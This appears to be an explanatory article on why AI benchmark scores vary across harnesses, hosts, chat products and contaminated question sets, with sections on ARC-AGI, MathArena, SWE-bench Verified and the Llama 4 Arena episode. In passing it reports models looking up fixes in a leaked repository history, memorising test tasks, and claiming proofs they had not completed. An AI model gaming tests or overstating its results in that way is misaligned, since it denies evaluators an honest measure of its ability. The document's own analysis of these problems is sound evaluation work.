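| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

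Astra scored 36 points higher in the Provider Adapter than in the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort, and 80 points higher at low effort. Reasoning effort greatly affected its score in the standard harness but hardly changed it in the Provider Adapter. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points.

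Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. ARC Prize ran each setting only once, so the table doesn't show how much scores vary between runs.

The higher-scoring runs also cost less. On games that Astra solved at the same effort in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. Within each harness, runs at maximum effort cost the least, probably because a model that understands the game finishes in fewer moves. All twelve runs still cost more than the $10,000 per run that ARC Prize's testing policy allows.

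News coverage again mixed results from different test conditions. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9%, achieved with the Provider Adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. The Next Web was one of them, and Constantin later corrected the comparison there. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which was still far above its predecessor's 7.8% and twice Opus 5's July score.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and has promised to label them. The summary list in ARC Prize's *Results* still needs careful reading, because it puts GPT-6's score from the Provider Adapter in the same column as GPT-5.6's from the standard harness. By November 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97% in that column, so close to the maximum that the scores can no longer rank them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra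 reached 100% with the Provider Adapter.

### Equal conditions or each model at its best

ARC Prize now uses the standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model performs with the context features its developer built for it.

Testing every model with the same software makes it easier to attribute score differences to the models, since no developer can raise its score with better software. ARC Prize also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games using only its own visible notes. Epoch AI warns that customising a harness for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark.

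One harness can handicap some models more than others. OpenAI's models learn to rely on reasoning that stays available, so they lose a lot when a harness deletes it. A model that habitually writes its plans into its replies would lose less. A ranking in a shared harness therefore partly reflects how well each model's training suits that harness. The comparison with people has a similar weakness. ARC Prize gave people and models the same information about the games, but a person also remembers what they were thinking on the previous move.

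Testing each model at its best comes closer to what customers get, and it suits questions about what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would have been poor evidence that the model couldn't learn unfamiliar games. Such an underestimate could do harm if a government or company used it to judge whether a model was dangerous.

The tester gives up some control with the Provider Adapter, because ARC Prize can't read the private reasoning it preserves or check how that reasoning produced the score. It's also hard to separate the model's contribution from the software's. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model run code, and Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the people in its study had no such tools.

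Harnesses also affect scores outside puzzle games, by up to 15 points on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. Simple question-and-answer tests are less sensitive to the test setup. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for an OpenAI open-weight model on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be due to chance.

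Testers can run both kinds of test if they can afford it. At retail prices, the twelve Astra runs cost about $359,000.

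## One model name, several services: hosting companies and chat products

A tester who keeps the harness fixed can still get different scores for one model name, because the model may be run by different companies and accessed through different products. Epoch AI measured the effect of the hosting company by running open-weight models through several hosts. Researchers at Stanford University measured the effect of the product by sending the same questions to models' APIs and to the matching chat products.

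### Epoch AI's test of hosting companies

Companies that download an open-weight model can sell access to it. Many testers reach these hosts through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes each request to one of them.

Epoch AI compared hosts by running GPQA Diamond on five models, keeping everything but the host the same: gpt-oss-120B (at three levels of reasoning effort), GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. It also ran GLM-4.6 on tau-bench, using the same host for the agent and the simulated customer. To save money, it averaged four runs instead of the usual 8 to 32. OpenRouter paid for the credits, and Epoch kept editorial control.

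Scores differed between hosts for every model, by amounts that varied from model to model. Chance can explain only the smaller gaps. Since the questions were the same, only run-to-run noise counts. For a model that scores 77%, the run-to-run error of a four-run average is at most

√( 0.77 × 0.23 / (4 × 198) ) = 0.015

or 1.5 points, which gives 2.1 points for the difference between two hosts. A gap of more than about four points probably has another cause.

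Epoch found several faults in how hosting companies served models. Some hosts rejected requests with rate-limit errors, mostly for GLM-4.6. Others returned empty answers, or cut answers off before they reached the token limit. SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras enforced lower token limits than they advertised, even when Epoch's request set a higher one. On Amazon Bedrock, gpt-oss-120B performed the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort, because the setting did not arrive correctly from OpenRouter. This fault is easy to miss because each answer looks normal on its own.

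The size of the gaps also depends on Epoch's scoring rule. Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and, if it still failed, marked the question wrong. If a host fails to answer 10% of the questions and the model gets 80% of the rest right, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, eight points below that of a host that answers every question with the same accuracy. The rule makes sense for judging hosts, since a customer gets nothing from a failed request. It would be misleading in a ranking of models, and on its Benchmarking Hub Epoch normally clears the errors before it reports a score.

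### Why new models fare worst

Hosts ran the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Bugs are common just after a release, when evaluators most want to publish a score, and disappear over time.

vLLM is an open-source program for serving models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how such bugs arose in an attempt to use it to run Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. On Moonshot's own API, the model made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests, all valid. The first attempt on vLLM produced 218 valid calls.

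Most of the problems came from the chat template, which turns a conversation into the single text the model reads. vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued with plain text instead of replying. When an earlier message was empty, the template inserted stray brackets and quotation marks. vLLM also discarded some usable tool calls because their labels did not exactly match the expected format.

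After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 calls were still invalid because the model sometimes called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's API prevents this with an extra component that restricts the model to the offered tools. A host can therefore run the published weights correctly and still score below the developer's service.

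Moonshot, which publishes the test behind these figures, explains in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that Kimi K2 performs inconsistently across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check. The test sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the resulting tool calls with a record from the official API, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. In the November 2025 results in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the model made 1,703 tool calls on the host Fireworks and 1,958 on the official API. All the Fireworks calls were valid, so a check of the format alone would have missed the difference.

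According to *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot has since added tests of mathematics, images and coding, and it gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do. Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades, but they can rerun the tool-calling test because it is open source. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that hosts of the same open model still differ in quality, and that their quality drifts over time.

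### The Stanford audit of chat products

Most people use closed models through a chat product, while most benchmark scores come from the API. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested whether the scores carry over. Between 6 March and 24 May 2026, they ran nine benchmarks on seven systems, five times through the API and five times through the website.

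Six of the benchmarks cover general knowledge and reasoning, using 858 questions picked from 28,659. The other three test social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy. The sycophancy test presents a personal conflict in two opposite versions and records whether the model sides with the narrator both times.

The researchers tried to rule out other causes of a gap. Their software waited until every session was ready, then submitted each question to all of them within seconds, so that an update between tests could not affect the comparison. They used new accounts with memory switched off, a fresh browser profile for each trial and a new chat for every question. They disabled web search and other tools, except in Gemini, where they could only instruct the model not to search. The same program graded both sets of answers, and human reviewers agreed with it on 98.7% of 1,280 items.

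| System | API's lead in accuracy (points) | Repeat agreement, API | Repeat agreement, chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | between 1.9 and 4.6 | 97.8% | 96.9% |

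The API scored 3.4 points higher on average. The standard error is 1.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 5.6.

Repeat agreement is the chance that two runs on the same question are both right or both wrong. It averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the chat products. If a model answers a question correctly with probability q, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the prediction variance. The number of runs needed for a given run-to-run error is proportional to that variance. Two runs of GPT-5.4 Thinking disagreed 3.5% of the time through the API and 9.1% in ChatGPT, so a tester would need about 2.6 times as many runs in ChatGPT for the same error.

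Scores on individual benchmarks differed much more than the averages. In the chat product, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points lower on the sycophancy test than through the API, and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Some scores were higher in the chat product. On the bias test, GPT-5.3 Instant rose from 91.5% through the API to 93.9% in ChatGPT, while GPT-5.4 Thinking fell from 92.8% to 90.8%, which reversed their ranking.

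Wang and colleagues also compared how the seven systems ranked on the two routes and found an average correlation of 0.52. Much of that disagreement may be noise. The correlation was only 0.11 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, but all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, and two sets of API runs might also rank such close scores differently. On the factual reliability test, where scores ranged from 12% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96. The accuracy gaps may also be smaller on the full benchmarks, because the shortened versions favour questions that separate models well.

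### Attempts to reproduce the gap

Chat products place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's question. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of these prompts to API requests for five of the systems. Repeat agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the level of the chat products. The average size of the accuracy gap, ignoring direction, barely changed, going from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The copies may be incomplete or out of date, so the real system prompts could still explain part of the gap.

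Changing the settings that control randomness in word choice had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the reasoning effort had a significant effect in only one of eight comparisons. But these trials covered four models and two benchmarks, and they left out WinoGrande and the sycophancy test, where the gaps were largest.

The audit can't identify the cause of the gap, because nobody outside the companies can confirm that the API and the chat product run the same version of a model. Wang and colleagues matched the two by name and documentation. If ChatGPT runs a different variant of GPT-5.4 Thinking, some of the gap comes from comparing two different models. The researchers also tested only one subscription plan per company, and customers on other plans may get something different.

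### A product that got worse while the API stayed the same

In early 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour. A bug caused the reasoning to be cleared on every later turn as well, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive, much as models do in ARC Prize's standard harness. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered scores by 3% on one of its evaluations. It had reversed all three changes by 20 April.

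Anthropic reports that the changes did not affect the API. An outsider who ran benchmarks through the API that spring would have seen no decline, and Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first either.

The quality of a model's responses can also drop when it is used through an API. Three infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of several Claude models in August and September 2025, and one of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

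### Comparing a service with a reference copy

A tester can run an open-weight model locally and check whether a host's answers could have come from the same weights. Because a model's output is partly random, a single answer proves little, and the tester has to compare many.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both sources. They measured how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which the text matches, then calculated

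distance = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the host's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model with the same settings, the distance is close to zero. To find out how large it can get by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. In summer 2024 this test flagged 11 of 31 services that offered Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

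A flagged service may still be honest. Lower precision, different sampling settings or a default system prompt can all change its answers. A dishonest host can also be hard to catch if it sends only some requests to a cheaper model. TokenRhythm Technologies designed *API-TAIL* (2026) for both problems. The tester feeds each answer to a local copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising the text is to that model:

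z = (surprise of the answer − surprise expected if the model wrote it) / standard deviation

Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the tester first finds the temperature at which z averages about zero. An answer from another model still stands out after this correction. The tester then counts the answers with z above 3 and compares the count with a threshold set from local runs under many legitimate settings.

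With 200 requests, API-TAIL wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When TokenRhythm replaced a tenth of the answers with another model's, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It never detected the substitution in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, which the developer itself hosted.

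*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) describes a way to identify a model without its weights. The method collects one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" and compares them with the answers that 94 known models usually give. With forty answers, it identified the right model 92.5% of the time.

In October 2026, Parikh tested 96 services on OpenRouter, and 92 matched the model they claimed to offer. One service that claimed to run Llama 4 Maverick was running Google's Gemma 4. It usually gave its name as Gemma 4, and the token counts OpenRouter billed were exactly those Gemma 4 would produce for the same messages. The host replied that it was running Meta's official release but did not address the token counts, and the service soon disappeared from OpenRouter. Another service behaved like the claimed model with reasoning switched off. Parikh could not explain the remaining two.

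On the day of the audit, when Parikh did not choose a host, OpenRouter sent four of ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick to the Gemma service. A tester who let OpenRouter choose the host would have measured a mixture of two models.

Parikh's method matches each service to the closest known model and tolerates small deviations, so the low number of mismatches is not evidence that hosts have become more faithful since 2024. When Parikh compared each service with others offering the same model, 22 of the 96 services differed significantly.

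### Silent changes and closed models

A tester can also use a service's own earlier answers as the reference. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the model's log probabilities for the next token. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

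This method is very sensitive and costs about 14 cents a year per service, but it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter return. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the model's text output and costs a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

Closed models are harder to check because outsiders have no copy of the weights. The best available reference is the developer's own API, which at least helps expose bad resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 services from three of these resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on the medical benchmark MedQA through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. A lower score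 could come from a faulty service rather than a substituted model, so Zhang and colleagues looked for answers that matched those of a specific other model.

No such comparison can show whether the developer's API runs the model that the developer tested before release. Comparing the API's current answers with its earlier ones can show that something changed, but not what. Text that the tester never sees may also influence the answers. Parikh was billed for 1,247 input tokens for a one-line question to Grok 4.7, against 12 for GPT-4o, and several OpenAI models gave the correct date although Parikh had not supplied it. Because these requests went through OpenRouter, Parikh could not tell whether OpenRouter or the developer had added the information.

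A dishonest host could also recognise the prompts from a published test and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore calls for prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

### Checks before trusting a score from a service

Testers with enough hardware can avoid hosting companies by running open weights on their own machines, but they would then have to find faults like those in the Kimi K2 set-up themselves. Testers who rely on a service can make several inexpensive checks.

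- Choose one host, switch off automatic rerouting, and publish the host's name and the test dates. *Reasoning Shift* (2026), for example, names a single host for each model it tested through OpenRouter.
- Reproduce a known score before running a new benchmark. Short questions are not enough for this, because some faults appear only in long answers or tool calls.
- Count errors, empty answers and cut-off answers separately from wrong ones. If they are common, fix the cause before reporting a score.
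- Run a few questions at the lowest and highest reasoning effort. If the number of reasoning tokens stays the same, the service is probably ignoring the setting.
- Compare the billed input tokens with those of other hosts of the same model. A constant surplus suggests added text or a different template. It doesn't prove substitution: of 19 services with a surplus in Parikh's audit, 15 still matched the claimed model.
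- Run a short identity test at the start and end of the evaluation, since the service may change in between. With closed models, also check whether a weaker model answered any blocked requests.
- Test the chat product itself if the claim is about the chat product. The company's terms may forbid automated use of its website, so the tester may have to enter the questions by hand.

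## University tests with newly written questions

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, can inflate a score even when the tester has the right model and settings. Outsiders can seldom search that data, but they can write or collect questions that did not exist when the developer trained the model, match their difficulty to an established benchmark, and compare the model's scores on the two sets. If the model does much worse on the new questions, memorisation probably raised its score on the old ones.

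The comparison works only if the difficulty matches, since harder questions lower a model's score whether or not it has memorised anything. Testing many models helps, because harder questions should lower most of their scores, while contamination should lower only some.

### GSM1k and a worked example

The best-known early test of this kind came from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. GSM8k, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, had been public since 2021. Scale AI had people write about 1,250 new problems without help from language models. It matched them to GSM8k on the number of steps, the size of the answers and the share that people solve.

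*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that scores fell by up to 8.0 points on the new set, GSM1k. Yi-6B-Chat lost the most, two models of Microsoft's Phi family lost 5.1 and 6.3 points, two versions of Llama 3 8B lost 5.4 and 6.2, and Gemma 7B lost 4.3. The strongest models of the time lost little or nothing. This is only weak evidence that the new problems were not much harder, because a model that solves nearly everything would also solve slightly harder problems.

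The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B scored 75.2% on the 1,319 questions of GSM8k and 69.0% on GSM1k. Chance could produce some of that gap:

SE (old test) = √( 0.752 × 0.248 / 1319 ) = 0.0119

SE (new test) = √( 0.690 × 0.310 / 1250 ) = 0.0131

SE (difference) = √( 0.0119² + 0.0131² ) = 0.0177

z = (0.752 − 0.690) / 0.0177 = 3.5

A gap this large would arise by chance about once in 2,000 comparisons. This estimate includes all the data noise because the two tests use different questions.

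For Gemma 7B, z is only 2.2. The published table lists a two-tailed p-value of 1.4%, but that is the one-tailed value. The two-tailed value is 2.8%, and in a table of many models, one or two such results could be due to chance.

Tests with few questions can reliably detect only large drops in score. If each test had only 30 questions, like a typical mathematics contest, the standard error of the difference would be 11.5 points. A drop of 6 points could easily be due to chance, and only a drop of about 23 points or more would be statistically significant.

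### MathArena's procedure

Mathematics competitions supply new, expert-checked questions every year. MathArena, run by ETH Zurich and Sofia University's INSAIT institute, tests models on these questions soon after each contest. *MathArena* (2025) covers more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions held in 2025, and reports that contamination had affected earlier benchmarks.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes the procedure. MathArena runs every question four times, using the developer's recommended settings and the highest token limit the API allows. A program checks the final answers, a language model checks them again, and a person reviews the fewer than 1% of cases where the two disagree. Where possible, MathArena first reproduces a score the developer has published, and it withholds its own results until it can explain any discrepancy.

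This first step matters because a faulty set-up lowers a score just as fresh questions do. Gemini 3 Flash did much worse than Google had reported until MathArena deleted the phrase "think step by step" from its prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 matched its published score on one contest but kept running out of tokens on harder problems, and the remedy was a setting that Anthropic's software warns against. On a set of programming puzzles, MathArena first allowed every model 20 tool calls. When it raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%.

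MathArena calculates its error bars as if four answers to one question were answers to four different questions, so a contest with 30 problems counts as 120. For a score of 80%, this gives a 95% range of about 7 points either way. In MathArena's simulations, this range was about right for repeated runs of the same contest. The range could be twice as wide for a claim about contests of this kind in general.

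### Written proofs in 2025 and 2026

Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires full proofs. They tested the first models within hours of the six problems being published. Each model wrote four solutions to each problem, and two judges with olympiad experience independently marked every solution out of seven.

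A May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 30% of the points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini scored between 19% and 25%. The other seven models scored below 5% and produced one perfect solution in 168 attempts. Models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem. At the time, leading models did about as well as top human competitors on contests that ask only for a number. The contrast shows that a final answer reveals little about the reasoning behind it. It is poor evidence of memorisation, because the olympiad is harder and demands a different skill.

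Some of the better models came out after the contest, when solutions were already online. The two papers differ on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of them. Petrov and colleagues count it as available before the contest, while *Beyond Benchmarks* gives the best model released before the contest a score just under 5%, which implies that Gemini came later.

Developers' own results on proofs are hard to compare with these. In July 2025, xAI announced 62% on the same olympiad for Grok 4 Heavy, a system that runs several copies of the model in parallel. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, which xAI paid for, points out that xAI graded the proofs itself and that company graders may award partial credit by different standards. Grok 4 Heavy had no API, so MathArena could test only the ordinary Grok 4. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, that model often gave an answer without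 a proof and scored 12%, or 21% with a short prompt that xAI had used in training. The model, the contest and the graders all differed from those behind xAI's 62%, so MathArena's scores cannot confirm or refute that figure.

A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the proofs in the 2026 olympiad. MathArena had three AI models grade the proofs together, then reviewed every solution by hand. A single AI judge could score proofs far too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66%, while the human reviewers gave them 47%.

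*TCSAlgBench* (2026) lists MathArena's results as of 18 September 2026 for two models, neither of them its developer's newest.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, a US school contest | 100% | 100% |
| HMMT February 2026, a harder school contest | 98% | 95% |
| Apex, 12 very hard contest problems | 80% | 81% |
| ArXivMath June 2026, questions from new research papers | 84% | 70% |

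The school contests can no longer rank leading models. MathArena has moved towards research mathematics. Each month it turns the abstracts of recent papers into questions with a single answer. A language model drafts about 200 questions, and about 30 remain after automatic filtering and human review.

GPT-5.5 scored 74% on the 103 questions from January to April and 84% on the June set. If the June set had the usual 30 or so questions, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, so the 10-point gap could easily be due to chance and doesn't show that the model improved.

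### The end of SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 software faults. Hidden tests check whether a model has repaired each one. For about a year and a half, most developers reported a score on this benchmark when they released a model. OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark on 23 February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

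The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. It examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, or 82 tasks, so a model that solved every task correctly could score as low as 84%, not far above the record.

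OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks. For certain tasks, the models could reproduce the original programmer's fix or details of the problem text from memory.

The two faults make each other worse. Tests that reject working solutions often do so because they require some detail of the original repair. A model that has memorized the repair will supply that detail, but one that works out its own solution may fail. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory more than better programming.

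Independent reruns don't remove this error. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a fresh run of current models by the benchmark's maintainers because the scores did not come from the developers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes reruns on 484 of the 500 tasks, and Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A rerun can reveal that a developer used a favourable harness or settings. But it tests a model that has memorised the same repairs, and it uses the same faulty tests, so both scores can be wrong even if they agree closely.

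Reruns do catch answers that leak from one tester's set-up. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. Its test environment contained the software's full history, including later changes, and the model had looked up the repairs there. In a rerun without that history, it would have had to work out the repairs itself.

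### Replications of training claims

University groups also use new questions to check claims about training methods. In early 2025, several teams released small open-weight models and reported that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, had made them much better at mathematics. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues retested these models and their starting models on identical hardware and software. They chose the best sampling settings for each model and averaged ten runs on the contests with few questions.

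| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model)** | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| **Qwen2.5 Math 7B (starting model)** | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15%. In the retest, Open-RS2 scored 2.6 points higher than its starting model on AIME 2024, with a standard error of 2.9, and only slightly higher on AIME 2025. DeepScaleR's gain held up on both contests.

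The lower half of the table resembles the GSM1k comparison. LIMR gained 10 points on the older contest and lost about one on the newer. Harder questions alone can't easily explain the difference, because the starting model was tested on the same two contests. Either the training taught LIMR something specific to the older questions, or its developers chose the version that happened to do well on them.

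Hochlehnert and colleagues sometimes judge results too harshly. FastCuRL's lead on AIME 2025 is 4.7 points, more than twice the standard error of 2.0, yet they conclude that its gain did not carry over significantly to that test. The spreads they print beside the scores are for single runs, and an average of ten runs is about three times as precise.

Those spreads help explain the original claims. Single-run scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, and one extra correct answer on a 30-question contest adds 3.3 points. Moving a model to different graphics processors changed its score by up to 8 points. A tight token limit or a missing chat template could lower it further. A team that runs its starting model once, with poor settings, can therefore find a large gain where there is none. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025)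 reports that some teams also gave the trained model more attempts at each question than the starting model, and that several prominent gains shrink or disappear when the attempts are equal.

The retest covered only small models from early 2025, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning works at large laboratories. Models trained on the written reasoning of larger models did improve on both contests. For example, OpenThinker scored 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.3% for its starting model.

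### How long a question stays new

A question is new only to models whose training ended before it appeared. Later models may have seen it, so a contest from February can be contaminated for a model released that summer. Replacing the questions each month keeps them fresh but leaves few in each batch. For this reason, MathArena uses its small proof contests to follow the field as a whole rather than to rank models. Private tests, such as those government institutes hold, can stay usable for longer.

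New questions also contain mistakes, especially if the tester wants hard questions. MathArena collected contest problems that the best models could not solve. Of the 24 that remained at a late stage, half were removed after closer checking because the problem or its official answer was faulty.

A model can also do well on new questions because it was trained on similar ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that training a model on a benchmark's practice questions raised its score almost as much as training it on the test questions. The score had become a poor guide to the model's performance on other kinds of problem, even though the model had not memorised the test.

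The dispute over Claude Opus 5 and Witness, Ning's private set of puzzle games, concerns this kind of practice. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, well ahead of the roughly 20% that Anthropic's Fable models reached, but The Decoder reports that it was statistically tied with Fable 5 and the open-weight model Kimi K3 on Witness. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, which suggests that it already knew games of that type. Kamradt of ARC Prize objected that a game with familiar mechanics may not test novelty. He also pointed out that Opus 4.8, which had beaten Opus 5 on one unusual Witness game, also beat it on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall.

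Ning later clarified that Opus 5's gains on Witness were small but broad. He expects developers to train hardest for the most prominent benchmark, and wider ability to follow as researchers add more varied tasks, as happened in coding. The uneven gains fit that account, but nobody has matched the difficulty of the two sets of games the way Scale AI matched GSM1k to GSM8k, so equal progress in reasoning could produce a large gain on one set and a small gain on the other.

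## Arena and Llama 4: rankings from users' votes

Arena's users write their own questions, which gives it a steady supply of new ones. They also judge the answers, so a model's rank depends on their preferences as well as the model's ability. In April 2025, Meta advertised a very high Arena score for its model Llama 4 Maverick, but the score belonged to a special version that Meta had not released. The version people could download ranked 32nd.

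### From votes to ratings

The site opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project based largely at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and then Arena. According to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a visitor who has read the two unnamed models' answers can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names and ignores any vote cast after that.

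A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every competitor a single rating R and assumes that only the difference between two ratings matters:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A model with a 50-point lead has a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−50/400)), or 57%. With a 100-point lead, the win rate is 1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)), or 64%, so the lower-rated model still wins more than a third of the votes.

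A program searches for the set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Arena can therefore compare models that were never paired in a vote. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. Real votes may differ from this prediction, for instance if A is better at code and C at poems.

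The formula also shows how precise a rating is. Between evenly matched models, one rating point changes the win rate by 0.00144, or about a seventh of a percentage point. The standard error after n votes against such opponents is then roughly

SE = ( 0.5 / √n ) / 0.00144 = 347 / √n

which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 3.5 points after 10,000. Arena lists a model once it has at least 1,000 votes, and usually waits for more. Because neighbouring models are often closer together than this, Arena prints a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own.

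### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 points on LMArena, which put it in second place. The announcement also linked to a download of Maverick, but that was a different version.

Testers soon noticed that Maverick did worse elsewhere than its Arena score suggested, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emojis. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to appeal to voters. Arena also promised to tighten its rules.

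Arena then tested the version Meta had released. By 12 April it ranked 32nd, and AINews lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the older models above it. The difference in quality may have been smaller than the fall in rank suggests, since many models' scores differed only marginally, according to The Decoder.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that Meta had trained the model on test questions and attributed the uneven results to hosting services that were still setting it up. Epoch AI compared hosts and found that such faults are common just after a release. They can't explain the Arena result, because the experimental and released versions were different models. A Meta spokesperson said the experimental version was optimised for chat and "also performs well on LM Arena".

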